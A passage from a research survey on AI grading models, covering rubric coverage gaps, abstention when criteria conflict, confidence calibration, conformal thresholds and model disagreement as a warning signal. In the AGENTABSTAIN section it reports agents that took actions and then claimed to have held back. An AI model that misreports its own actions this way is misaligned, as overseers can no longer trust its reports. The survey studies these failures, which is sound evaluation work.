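For the delegation memo, the grader should list revocability and find no criterion that names it. The record may include "considered, not needed, because every purchase is cancellable", but that reason fails here. A version that the hospital could revoke in 30 days would be clearly better and would get the same six verdicts, so the answer is "left out: whether the hospital can revoke the authority". For the glove order, the considerations would be price, quality and delivery. The criteria on information and alternatives don't name these either, so a literal grader would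 write "none" three times. Step four should correct this, since a much worse price would presumably change the verdict on whether the choice follows from the rest of the memo. The prompt is weak here, and someone would have to test it on routine purchases before relying on it.

It probably helps to ask for step one before the grader sees the criteria, because a grader that has just read six questions may think only of those six. The answer should go in its own field and not affect the score. If the grader could lower the score whenever it thought of something outside the criteria, it would be grading on a criterion that nobody had approved.

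Nobody seems to have published a test of such a prompt on coverage gaps. In Nagl's proposal, the nearest to this, the grader flags any exam answer that takes a route the rubric's author did not foresee, however confident the grader is in its verdicts. Nagl also discusses reserving up to a tenth of the points for things such as an unforeseen but sound solution. The grader could award these points only with a written reason. But the survey found no automatic grader of legal answers that anyone had tested on alternative solutions. The prompt also works only if the grader thinks of revocability in step one, and a model with the same blind spot as the rubric's writers will not, however the prompt is worded.

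### When the listed criteria conflict

The most detailed evidence on when graders should decline to pick a winner concerns unstated trade-offs between criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to "How can I get to campus?" The first mentions walking and the bus, and says walking is free. The second recommends one option in a few words.

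| Criterion | First answer | Second answer | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under weighting 1 and loses by the same margin under weighting 2. The rubric permits both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

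The general rule is that a winner needs support under every permitted weighting. Let $x_k$ be the first answer's score on criterion $k$ minus the second's, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The first answer wins only if

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0,$$

and the second wins only if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. Otherwise the rule withholds a verdict. In the travel example the sum runs from $-0.40$ to $+0.40$, so it does. If the rubric says only that every criterion counts for something, the rule becomes very simple. An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

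Pan and colleagues built a benchmark, TradeoffBench, to test whether model graders follow this simple version. It contains pairs of answers to easy problems, such as which of 66 and 11 is larger, with five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the graders saw only a list of which answer, if either, was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves. The instructions were to return "underdetermined" whenever each answer was better on at least one criterion, and they explicitly banned invented weights, priorities and majority votes.

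Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off named the winner in all 2,566 pairs where one answer was at least as good on every criterion, and recognised all 289 ties. On the 1,345 conflicts, they often picked a winner anyway. Mistral-Small-24B did so in 9% of cases and GLM-4-9B in 81%, with the other four in between. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers, many of the choices changed, which suggests that position influenced them. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, so the models had applied the majority rule that the instructions banned.

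Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. Three models with reasoning enabled judged every possible pattern of five comparisons and broke the rule on only 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. They also got all 3,402 easy cases right, so they weren't simply declining everything.

A grader usually has to read the answers as well, and it may have no rule about conflicts. Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol the text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. When the prompt stated the rule, the model never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off unspecified, the model picked one in 176 of the 400 presentations, although its own verdicts on the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), it didn't state the premise behind its choice, such as "correctness matters more than brevity". The output format changed along with the instructions, so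 the rule may not account for the whole difference.

Stating the rule also fails when the grader doesn't detect the conflict. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot responses on which four human raters all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations, and three smaller reasoning models did so in more than half of theirs. Each time, the model had judged one response at least as good as the other on every criterion, so it applied the rule correctly to judgments that the human raters would have disputed.

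TradeoffBench tests for a missing trade-off rule, not a missing criterion. The prompts that included the answers' text told graders not to infer additional criteria, so a grader that pointed out a missing one would have disobeyed. A conflict between criteria is visible in the verdicts, and Pan and colleagues recommend having ordinary code apply the trade-off rule, which requires no judgment from the model. But decisions A and B have no conflict. Their verdicts match, so every difference $x_k$ is zero and the correct label under the benchmark's rule would be "equal". Pan and colleagues note that equal scores don't mean a person would be indifferent, and that choosing between such a pair requires an assumption from outside the specification. For A and B, revocability would be one such assumption.

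The way the models failed does carry over. GPT-6.1-sol showed it could leave a conflict undecided when the prompt contained the rule, but without the rule it often filled in what the rubric lacked and didn't mention it. A grader that reads revocability into "frame" without saying so does much the same thing. This is some reason to ask the grader the whole-rubric question directly, though it doesn't show that the grader would answer it well.

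### Labels that leave no room for "both"

A developer who wants a grader that abstains well usually chooses one by comparing candidates' answers with human labels. Most labelling schemes force the human raters to pick one answer too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show how this forced choice can favour the wrong grader.

A rater may find more than one rating reasonable. For example, a comment might be toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Under forced choice, the rater must answer yes or no. Under response-set elicitation, the rater selects every answer that seems reasonable, which can include both. Adding a "maybe" option would preserve the same information, provided that raters always used it for these cases.

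Suppose (with invented numbers) that hospital staff judge whether a contract's terms are "appropriate". Of 100 raters, 40 think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 think that both are. Under forced choice, the share answering yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.40 + 0.40f,$$

where $f$ is the share of undecided raters who settle on yes. If $f$ is 0.9, then 76% answer yes, and if $f$ is 0.25, only 50% do. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases. A model grader that shared those opinions exactly but resolved the undecided cases the other way would seem to disagree with the staff, and might lose to a grader that understood the contracts less well.

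Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that graders selected by validation with forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, from a single toxicity task with five models. Both figures come from particular comparisons and don't measure how much performance a typical developer would lose.

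The indeterminacy in this work comes from items and criteria that a rater can read in several ways. The six criteria in the hospital example may not have this problem, since every rater could agree that the delegation memo meets all of them. Letting raters tick both "yes" and "no" would then reveal nothing about revocation. The result still matters for gaps because it has implications for the calibration set, the cases with trusted labels that a developer uses to measure a grader's errors. If the only labels are "met" and "not met", a grader that correctly reports a missing criterion gets no credit, and it loses points if the developer counts anything except a verdict as an error. So the people who label the set need to answer the whole-rubric question as well.

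### Whether models abstain when they should

Research on question answering gives a rough idea of how readily models notice that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 datasets to collect more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. One is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or depend on personal opinion. The researchers made some mathematics questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

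None of the 20 models tested abstained reliably on all the datasets, and larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. When they should have abstained, two models with extra training in reasoning did so 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. The tested models are now old (GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 were among the strongest), so these rates are weak evidence about current graders.

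This seems to contradict TradeoffBench, where reasoning helped a great deal, but the two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks. The TradeoffBench graders had a precise rule for when to withhold a verdict and a label for doing so, while the models in AbstentionBench had to realise for themselves that the question lacked something. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing the situations that call for abstention, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without many more mistaken abstentions. That supports asking graders explicitly about omissions, though it is unclear how far this can be taken with rubrics. The prompt could mention general kinds of omission, such as effects on other people or steps that nobody can undo, but each kind listed is close to being a new, loosely worded criterion, and the list will also have gaps.

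Deleting the context of a mathematics problem partly resembles making a seeded gap, a coverage gap that a tester creates on purpose by removing a criterion. But a problem without its numbers can't be solved, so a model that attempts it runs into trouble. A grader can finish applying the hospital's rubric without difficulty even when it has no criterion on revocation.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested agents that carry out tasks with software tools. They wrote each task in two versions. The agent should act in one, but in the other a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction in the instructions, or a tool that fails, means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that acts at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

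The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the 263 pairs. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Being better at the first kind did not make a model better at the second. The models did best when a suitable tool was missing or a tool broke down, passing 61% of pairs on average, and worse when information was missing, ambiguous or contradictory, passing 40%. An agent has to stop when it lacks a tool but can often carry on when it lacks information, so a gap in the rubric's coverage again looks like one of the harder cases. Models released since the spring of 2026 may do better.

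The agents abstained correctly about as often on tasks that would change something, such as deleting a file (58.5%), as on tasks that only asked for a report (61.8%). Liu and colleagues conclude that the prospect of changing something did not make the models more careful. Judging someone else's decision is a different task from acting, but the result is not encouraging for a detector that, as in the hospital case, has to notice that a rubric lacks a criterion on revocability.

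The agents also took the action and then claimed to have held back in 115 (2.6%) of the runs where they should have abstained. A grader could fail similarly by remarking in an explanation that the rubric seems incomplete and then returning six "true" values. Searching the explanations for such remarks might recover some lost warnings, but would probably also produce false alarms. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the models' written reasoning as abstentions, more of the abstentions were mistaken.

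### Abstaining to avoid hard cases

A grader can also abstain too much, and this may not show in the usual accuracy figure. Suppose the hospital has 100 memos with trusted labels. The grader is right on 95% of the 80 easy ones and 60% of the 20 hard ones, or 88% overall. If it abstains on all the hard memos, its accuracy on the rest is 95%, though it grades no better than before. The share graded, meaning the fraction of cases it scores, has fallen to 80%, so a developer needs to report both numbers. Matching human accuracy can require much more abstention than this. Nagl cites a calculus exam in which people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined results were as accurate as human grading.

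Abstaining on hard cases does not help a grader catch gaps in the rubric. The delegation memo is easy to grade on the six criteria because it is clear, complete and well argued. A grader that abstains when the criteria are difficult to apply, or when its confidence score falls below a threshold, might skip a fifth of the hospital's decisions and still give the memo 1.0.

Pan and colleagues tested strict abstention on 30,425 comparisons in which people rated two chatbots on four criteria and also named an overall winner. The strict rule, which withholds a verdict whenever the criteria conflict, settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Among the settled comparisons where the person had an overall preference, the rule disagreed with it in 0.9%. When they allowed each criterion a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, the rule settled another 2.5% of the comparisons and disagreed with people on 3.9% of these.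 Choosing whichever chatbot won on more criteria settled 87.8%. The published counts imply that this majority rule disagreed with people on about 11% of the comparisons that it settled but the strict rule did not. The strict rule therefore sets aside riskier cases, but people usually agreed with the majority rule when it settled one of them. An organisation that can say how it trades off its criteria would do better to write that down than to have its grader abstain on every conflict.

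The whole-rubric question invites a different kind of over-flagging, because a grader can nearly always think of something the rubric omits. The model that Aich and colleagues tested usually found fault even with sound rubrics, and a grader with that habit would flag the glove order because the rubric doesn't mention the colour of the boxes. Step four of the prompt is meant to filter out such flags, since a different colour would not make the purchase clearly better or worse. Reviewers can also reject them, but they will soon stop reading flags carefully if most are like this one.

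Pairs like those Liu and colleagues used could measure both errors together. The tester gives the grader the memo for decision B twice, once with the hospital's six criteria and once with a seventh added, on whether the hospital can revoke the authority. The grader passes if it reports that the criteria omit revocability the first time and reports no important omission the second time. A grader that flags B both times may just be reacting to an unusual contract, and it fails the pair even though its first answer was correct.

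## Using one grader's uncertainty as a warning

A grader can be unsure of a verdict without abstaining. A "met" verdict might be one the grader would give every time, or it might have been close to "unmet", but the pipeline records both the same way. Several methods capture this difference by attaching a confidence to each verdict, usually a number from 0 to 1, so that the pipeline can keep the confident verdicts and flag the others. These methods are fairly good at finding wrong verdicts, but there is much less reason to think they find missing criteria.

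### Ways of getting a confidence value

A confidence value should be calibrated and should rank verdicts well. It is calibrated if verdicts with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. It ranks well if right verdicts tend to get higher values than wrong ones. AUROC, used earlier for novelty scores, also measures this ranking, and 0.5 again means no better than chance. A grader that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which cases to check.

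Reading a grader's confidence from its token probabilities takes the least computation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single token such as "true", its probability can serve as the confidence. These probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) points out that single-token methods don't suit graders that write out their reasoning first.

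Any grader can be asked to state its confidence, but the answers are often useless. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four open-weight graders on three sets of human preferences in *SCOPE: Selective Conformal Optimized Pairwise LLM Judging* (unrelated to the *SCOPE* on out-of-scope requests). Stated confidence ranked verdicts no better than chance (AUROC 0.45 to 0.50), while token probabilities did better (0.66 to 0.80).

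In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026), a recent OpenAI model read descriptions of three-sided dice and predicted how 100 rolls would come out. Its stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when it gave a weak hint, although its errors were about the same size in both cases. Perhaps the model was confident that an even split was the best available guess, not that the guess was close.

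Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and takes the share of runs that agree as the grader's confidence. It requires more computation (Radharapu and colleagues used ten runs) and can fail when a model repeats the same mistake. When their 70-billion-parameter Llama grader judged which answers were correct, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21 with repeated sampling and 0.13 with stated confidence. The gap was only 0.025 with a probe, a small linear model that predicts from the grader's internal activations whether its verdict is right. However, training a probe requires labelled verdicts and access to the grader's internals.

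A pipeline can also turn the randomness off and vary the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the judgment. Badshah and colleagues show the grader two responses in both orders and average the results. If the grader gives one response a 0.9 chance of being better in one order and 0.3 in the other, the average is 0.6, which is lower because much of the 0.9 came from position. This raised AUROC over plain token probabilities in every test, though sometimes only slightly. A pipeline can apply the same idea to a single criterion by paraphrasing the question.

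### Ignorance and disagreement

Suppose a grader is 50% confident that a contract's terms are "appropriate". The grader may know too little about hospital contracts, which an expert could fix, or experts may themselves be evenly split, so that asking one more would not help. Statisticians call the grader's ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the experts' disagreement aleatoric uncertainty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of aleatoric uncertainty from an OpenAI rubric for political bias, which uses terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, so even a better-informed grader would not find a single right reading.

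Lail separates the two kinds of uncertainty by treating the grader's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of expert labels, then adding the real labels. Let $p$ be the unknown split of expert opinion and $m$ the current best estimate of it. With $H$ for entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split between two answers and 0 when everyone agrees,

$$H(m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

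Suppose the grader predicts an even split on "appropriate", and the method treats that prediction as worth two labels. Before any real labels arrive, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.72 is disagreement and 0.28 is ignorance. Then 98 experts label the question and split 49 to 49. The total is still 1 bit, but ignorance has fallen to about 0.007. A pipeline that used only the total would keep sending this question to experts, though more labels would add almost no information.

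Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Having experts label the 10% of items ranked highest for ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3. The grader was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so the experiment did not really test whether the method can find the least familiar ones.

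A coverage gap can exist without either kind of uncertainty. Experts would agree that decision B, the irrevocable grant of authority, is worse than decision A, and the grader can answer every question in the rubric with certainty for both decisions.

### Keeping only the confident cases

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for graders that choose the better of two responses. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the system grades only the cases where the graders' confidence is high enough to guarantee that target. Much of the later work builds on this method.

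The confidence value comes from "simulated annotators". A prompt shows the model five examples of choices that one person made and asks what that person would choose now. The method averages the probabilities from five such prompts, each with a different person's examples. With GPT-4-turbo on a set of chatbot comparisons, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.217 with token probabilities to 0.095 with simulated annotators, and AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.723. Replacing the choices in the examples with random ones still gave 0.113 and 0.705, so most of the improvement on that dataset seems to come from varying the prompt rather than imitating particular people.

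The next step is to choose a threshold $\lambda$ using a calibration set, here usually 500 comparisons with human labels. Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable rate of disagreement and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that the promise fails because the calibration set was unlucky. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold satisfies

$$P(\text{grader agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

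To find the threshold, the method starts with a very strict one and counts the disagreements among the calibration cases that pass. It then computes an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement, loosens the threshold a little, and repeats until the bound exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10% and 100 calibration cases pass. Five disagreements give an upper bound of about 9.1%, which is acceptable, but six give a bound just over 10%, so the method stops and uses the previous threshold.

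The last part is a cascade in which Mistral-7B, a small and cheap model, grades first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to GPT-3.5-turbo, then if necessary to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system abstains. Jung and colleagues repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data. With $\delta$ at 10%, at least 90% of the runs should meet the target.

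| Method | Summaries, target 90%: share graded | Runs meeting target | Chatbot answers, target 85%: share graded | Runs meeting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo grades everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, taking its confidence at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4-turbo, calibrated without the upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

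On the chatbot answers, the cascade agreed with people on 85.8% of the cases it graded, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4-turbo on all cases. The cascade used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of the grading, but it left more than a third of the cases ungraded.

Jung and colleagues also checked what kind of case the system declined to grade. Three to five people judged each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of the judges agreed with the majority when the system graded the case, and 81.5% did when it abstained. The abstentions did not depend noticeably on superficial features such as the responses' relative length. This is good evidence that the confidence values track something real, but they partly track how contested a case is, and hardly anyone would contest that B is worse than A.

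Later work has mostly extended the guarantee or graded more cases under it. With a 10% limit on errors, Badshah and colleagues kept the average error rate between 9.7% and 9.9% in every test, while the share of cases graded ranged from 24.6% for a small model on difficult conversations to 98.3% for a larger one on an easier benchmark. Their guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, which is weaker than a guarantee for nearly every set. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that with 20 responses to choose from, higher confidence often stopped meaning higher agreement with people. They restored the relationship by having the grader make a shortlist first. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers graders that give ratings, producing an interval around each rating and using its width as the measure of uncertainty.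 Most of this work concerns choices between responses, and Badshah and colleagues include rubric scoring in their list of future extensions.

### Weighting each criterion by its certainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* that a grader may be sure that an answer has the right format but unsure whether its tone is warm. If a rubric weights the two criteria equally, the doubtful verdict can decide a close comparison. Their method, uncertainty-aware rubric weighting, bases each criterion's weight on how stable its verdict is.

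For each criterion, the grader answers six paraphrases of the question, with the randomness turned off. The average vote $\hat{v}$ is the share of "yes" answers, and the majority decides the verdict. The method also needs a calibration set of verdicts with known correct answers. For each one, it records the distance $s_i$ between the average vote and the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The distance is 0 if all six answers were right and 1 if all six were wrong.

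For a new criterion, nobody knows the correct answer, so the method measures the distance $s$ between the average vote and the majority's verdict. It then computes a conformal p-value, which compares this distance with those in the calibration set:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{N + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration verdicts and $\#$ counts those at least as far from the correct answer. Suppose the hospital has 99 of them. The grader checks whether a memo compares at least three real options and says yes to five of the six paraphrases, so $\hat{v} = 5/6$ and $s = 1/6$. If 9 of the 99 calibration distances are $1/6$ or more, then

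$$p = \frac{1 + 9}{99 + 1} = 0.10.$$

A unanimous verdict has $s = 0$. Every calibration distance is at least 0, so the verdict's p-value is $(1+99)/100 = 1$. If the other five criteria are unanimous, the raw weights add up to 5.1. After the method rescales them to add up to 1, the doubtful criterion counts for about 2% of the score, compared with 17% under equal weighting.

The guarantee covers only correct verdicts. For any $\alpha$, the chance that a verdict is correct and also gets a raw weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$, so the method will rarely dismiss a correct verdict as doubtful. The guarantee does not limit how often a wrong verdict gets full weight, and a verdict that is wrong under all six paraphrases always gets it.

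Pan, Yang and colleagues tested how often the weighted score picked the response people preferred. The table gives accuracy with equal weights, then with their method.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen 3.8 Max | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 78.0% → 80.2% | 79.1% → 81.9% | 80.3% → 81.8% |
| ResearchQA | 63.3% → 69.8% | 60.9% → 69.2% | 63.0% → 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 72.9% → 79.2% | 74.4% → 78.6% | 73.1% → 75.7% |
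| RewardBench (hard chat questions) | 76.6% → 81.0% | 78.2% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 78.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 62.5% → 75.9% | 67.9% → 72.1% | 73.0% → 76.9% |

Accuracy improved in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Some of the gain comes from taking a majority vote rather than from the weights. In the comparison with the largest gain, voting with equal weights reached 68.2%. In training, using the new weights in the reward raised a small Qwen model's win rate on a chat benchmark from 61.9% to 76.5%.

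In another experiment, which matters more for coverage, they replaced RubricBench's human-checked rubrics with ones that a model had written. Qwen 3.8 Max's accuracy with equal weights fell from 79.1% to 53.8%, which is close to guessing, and uncertainty weighting raised it only to 55.1%. Changing the rubrics therefore affected accuracy far more than weighting the criteria by the grader's uncertainty did, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model's rubrics left things out or asked for the wrong things.

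### When the new case is unlike the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they would be just as likely to occur in any other order. If the new verdict is exchangeable with the 99 in the calibration set, its distance from the correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is one of the ten largest is 10%. But if the 99 verdicts concern purchases of gloves and pumps and the new one concerns a grant of standing authority, the ranks may not be equally likely. The formula still returns 0.10, but the actual chance may differ.

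A method can still work when its guarantee doesn't apply. Pan, Yang and colleagues took their calibration set from a separate collection of rubrics, chosen for its range of subjects, and the weights still improved accuracy on all five benchmarks. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) studies models that answer questions rather than grade. It reports that its confidence values stayed better calibrated than token probabilities when the language of the questions changed, even though the change voided the guarantee. So when exchangeability fails, there is reason to test the confidence values again, but they may still be useful.

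Jung and colleagues tested one change by calibrating on responses from some chatbots and grading responses from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but the questions came from the same source. This is more like the hospital getting memos from a new purchasing agent than getting a new kind of decision. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even a change of model can cause problems, because reusing one calibration set to estimate the accuracy of several models can noticeably distort the estimates, especially comparisons between the models.

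Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well a correction for a grader's stated confidence, learned on one task, worked on another. They used thirteen graders and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. In the main experiment, with eight small graders, Platt scaling, a common correction, made the confidence values worse than the uncorrected ones in 34% of transfers. This fell to 12% when they learned the correction from 16 labelled cases of the new task. A simpler correction with only one adjustable number did harm less often, in 13% of transfers, or 9% with the 16 new labels. Each task had only 40 items, so the exact rates are uncertain.

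They also prove that some labels or assumptions about the new task are unavoidable. Suppose every case in the new task looks the same to the grader, and its verdicts could be right either a quarter or three quarters of the time. Without labels, the two scenarios produce identical data, so any method must report the same confidence in both. That confidence is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

Even the best choice of method may not carry over from one dataset to another. Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on one collection of comparisons and tested them on two others. The probes were better calibrated than every alternative for all six main graders on JudgeBench, the harder of the two. On RewardBench, they were less well calibrated than stated confidence for all six, apparently because the graders were right often enough to nearly justify a level of confidence that is usually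 too high.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a missing criterion. It tested small models that choose from a fixed list of options and abstain when a calibrated risk score is too high. In one test, the correct option was deleted, so every possible answer was wrong. The two main systems abstained on 36% and 40% of these items with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and on 17% and 41% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The 41% is an average of three training runs that gave 72%, 14% and 38%. So the models were usually confident enough in a wrong option not to abstain. Larger models may do better, but a coverage gap is probably harder to notice than a deleted answer or the deleted context of a mathematics problem.

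### Certain of all six verdicts

Even if the hospital calibrated every confidence value perfectly, the delegation memo would still pass, because it meets all six criteria under any fair paraphrase. Each criterion would get a raw weight of 1 for both decision A and decision B. The rubric has no criterion for revocability, so the pipeline would have no votes on it to average and no token probability to read.

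A cascade could make the problem worse. The cheapest grader would be confident enough to grade the memo itself, so the memo would never reach the strongest grader, which is presumably the most likely to point out the missing exit.

A gap can affect confidence if the grader sometimes reads revocability into "frame". Perhaps two of the six paraphrases of that criterion get a "yes" for B and the other four get a "no". If all six get a "yes" for A, the wobble is a real sign of the gap. But uncertainty weighting would then suppress it. The majority verdict on "frame" is "no", at a distance of $1/3$ from the average vote. If 4 of the 99 calibration distances are that large, the raw weight is 0.05, and B's score is

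$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0}{5 \times 1 + 0.05} \approx 0.99.$$

With equal weights, B would have scored 0.83, which might have led someone to look into it.

Rescaling the weights hides even more of the grader's uncertainty. If the grader wavered on all six criteria and each had a raw weight of 0.05, each rescaled weight would be one sixth, the same as if all six verdicts had been unanimous. Pan, Yang and colleagues designed the weights to make scores more accurate, so this isn't a criticism of their results, but a pipeline that uses the weights should store the raw values and base its flags on them.

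Such flags would still be hard to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate ambiguity in the rubric from other sources of uncertainty, so a merely badly worded criterion would raise the same flag as a gap. Changing only the revocation clause would help interpret a flag, and running that test with six paraphrases could reveal a shift in the votes on "frame" that is too small to flip the verdict.

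The pipeline could also measure the grader's confidence that the rubric leaves something out. It would ask the grader about the whole rubric in six different wordings and count how often the answer is "left out: whether the hospital can revoke the authority". Four or five such answers out of six would justify a reviewer's time, even if the grader showed no uncertainty about any listed criterion. Turning that count into a probability would require a calibration set of decisions with known gaps, and a new kind of decision may have a gap unlike any in that set.

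## Using disagreement among graders as a warning

If a grader never accounts for revocability, running it six times won't help much, but a different grader might account for it. Graders should reach much the same verdicts when the rubric covers a decision well, but when it leaves something out, each grader has to rely more on its own judgment, and those judgments may differ. A pipeline could run several graders and treat disagreement as a warning.

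The idea resembles query by committee, a method that Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992 for choosing which training examples to label when a developer has many and can label only a few. In the version that *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes, a committee of models classifies each example, and a person labels the examples on which the models disagree most. On a yes-or-no question, disagreement peaks when the committee splits in half. *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) explains that a label provides as much information as there was uncertainty about it beforehand, and that disagreement estimates this uncertainty.

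The original method assumes that the labels contain no noise, so a disagreement always reflects something the committee has yet to learn. It also assumes that one of the available labels is right. A committee choosing between "met" and "unmet" can disagree about a criterion but has no label for a missing criterion.

To look for disagreement, the hospital could have several purchasing agents handle the same purchase and compare their decisions, or have several graders mark the same memo. Comparing the agents' decisions seems the more promising way to find gaps in the rubric, because agents can differ on something that no criterion mentions.

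### Measuring how far the answers differ

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models' answers to find faults in a model specification, a document in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. A specification is much longer than a rubric but can be used in a similar way, since graders can check responses against it and developers can train models on the results.

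The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They sampled 150,000 random pairs and had three reasoning models write user requests that forced a choice between the two values. Because many requests were too neutral to be difficult, the models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one request, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. After removing refusals and incomplete requests, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, of which they estimated about 300,000 were reasonably distinct.

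Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible answers to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then matched each real answer to the closest of these, because asking a model to score the answers directly gave unreliable numbers.

Write $r_i^v$ for the score of model $i$'s answer on value $v$. For a request $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

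$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\bigl(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\bigr),$$

which is the larger of the two standard deviations. Suppose five models answer the cloud request, and their answers score 6, 5, 1, 2 and 6 on doing what the user asked. The mean is 4, the squared differences from it add up to 22, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{22/5} \approx 2.1$. On the other value, sound business advice, the same answers score 2, 2, 4, 3 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. So $D$ is 2.1.

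Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more among the models' scores as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at this threshold at least two models must be three or more points apart. Three points separate strongly favouring a value from being neutral about it. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the twelve models.

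### What the disagreements revealed

High disagreement could simply mean that the companies want different things from their models. To test whether disagreement is linked to a specification, Zhang and colleagues looked at the five OpenAI models, which share the same one. Three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) checked each answer against the specification's full text, and the majority decided whether to flag the answer as non-compliant or ambiguous.

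| Scenarios (1,000 sampled from each group) | All five answers pass | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

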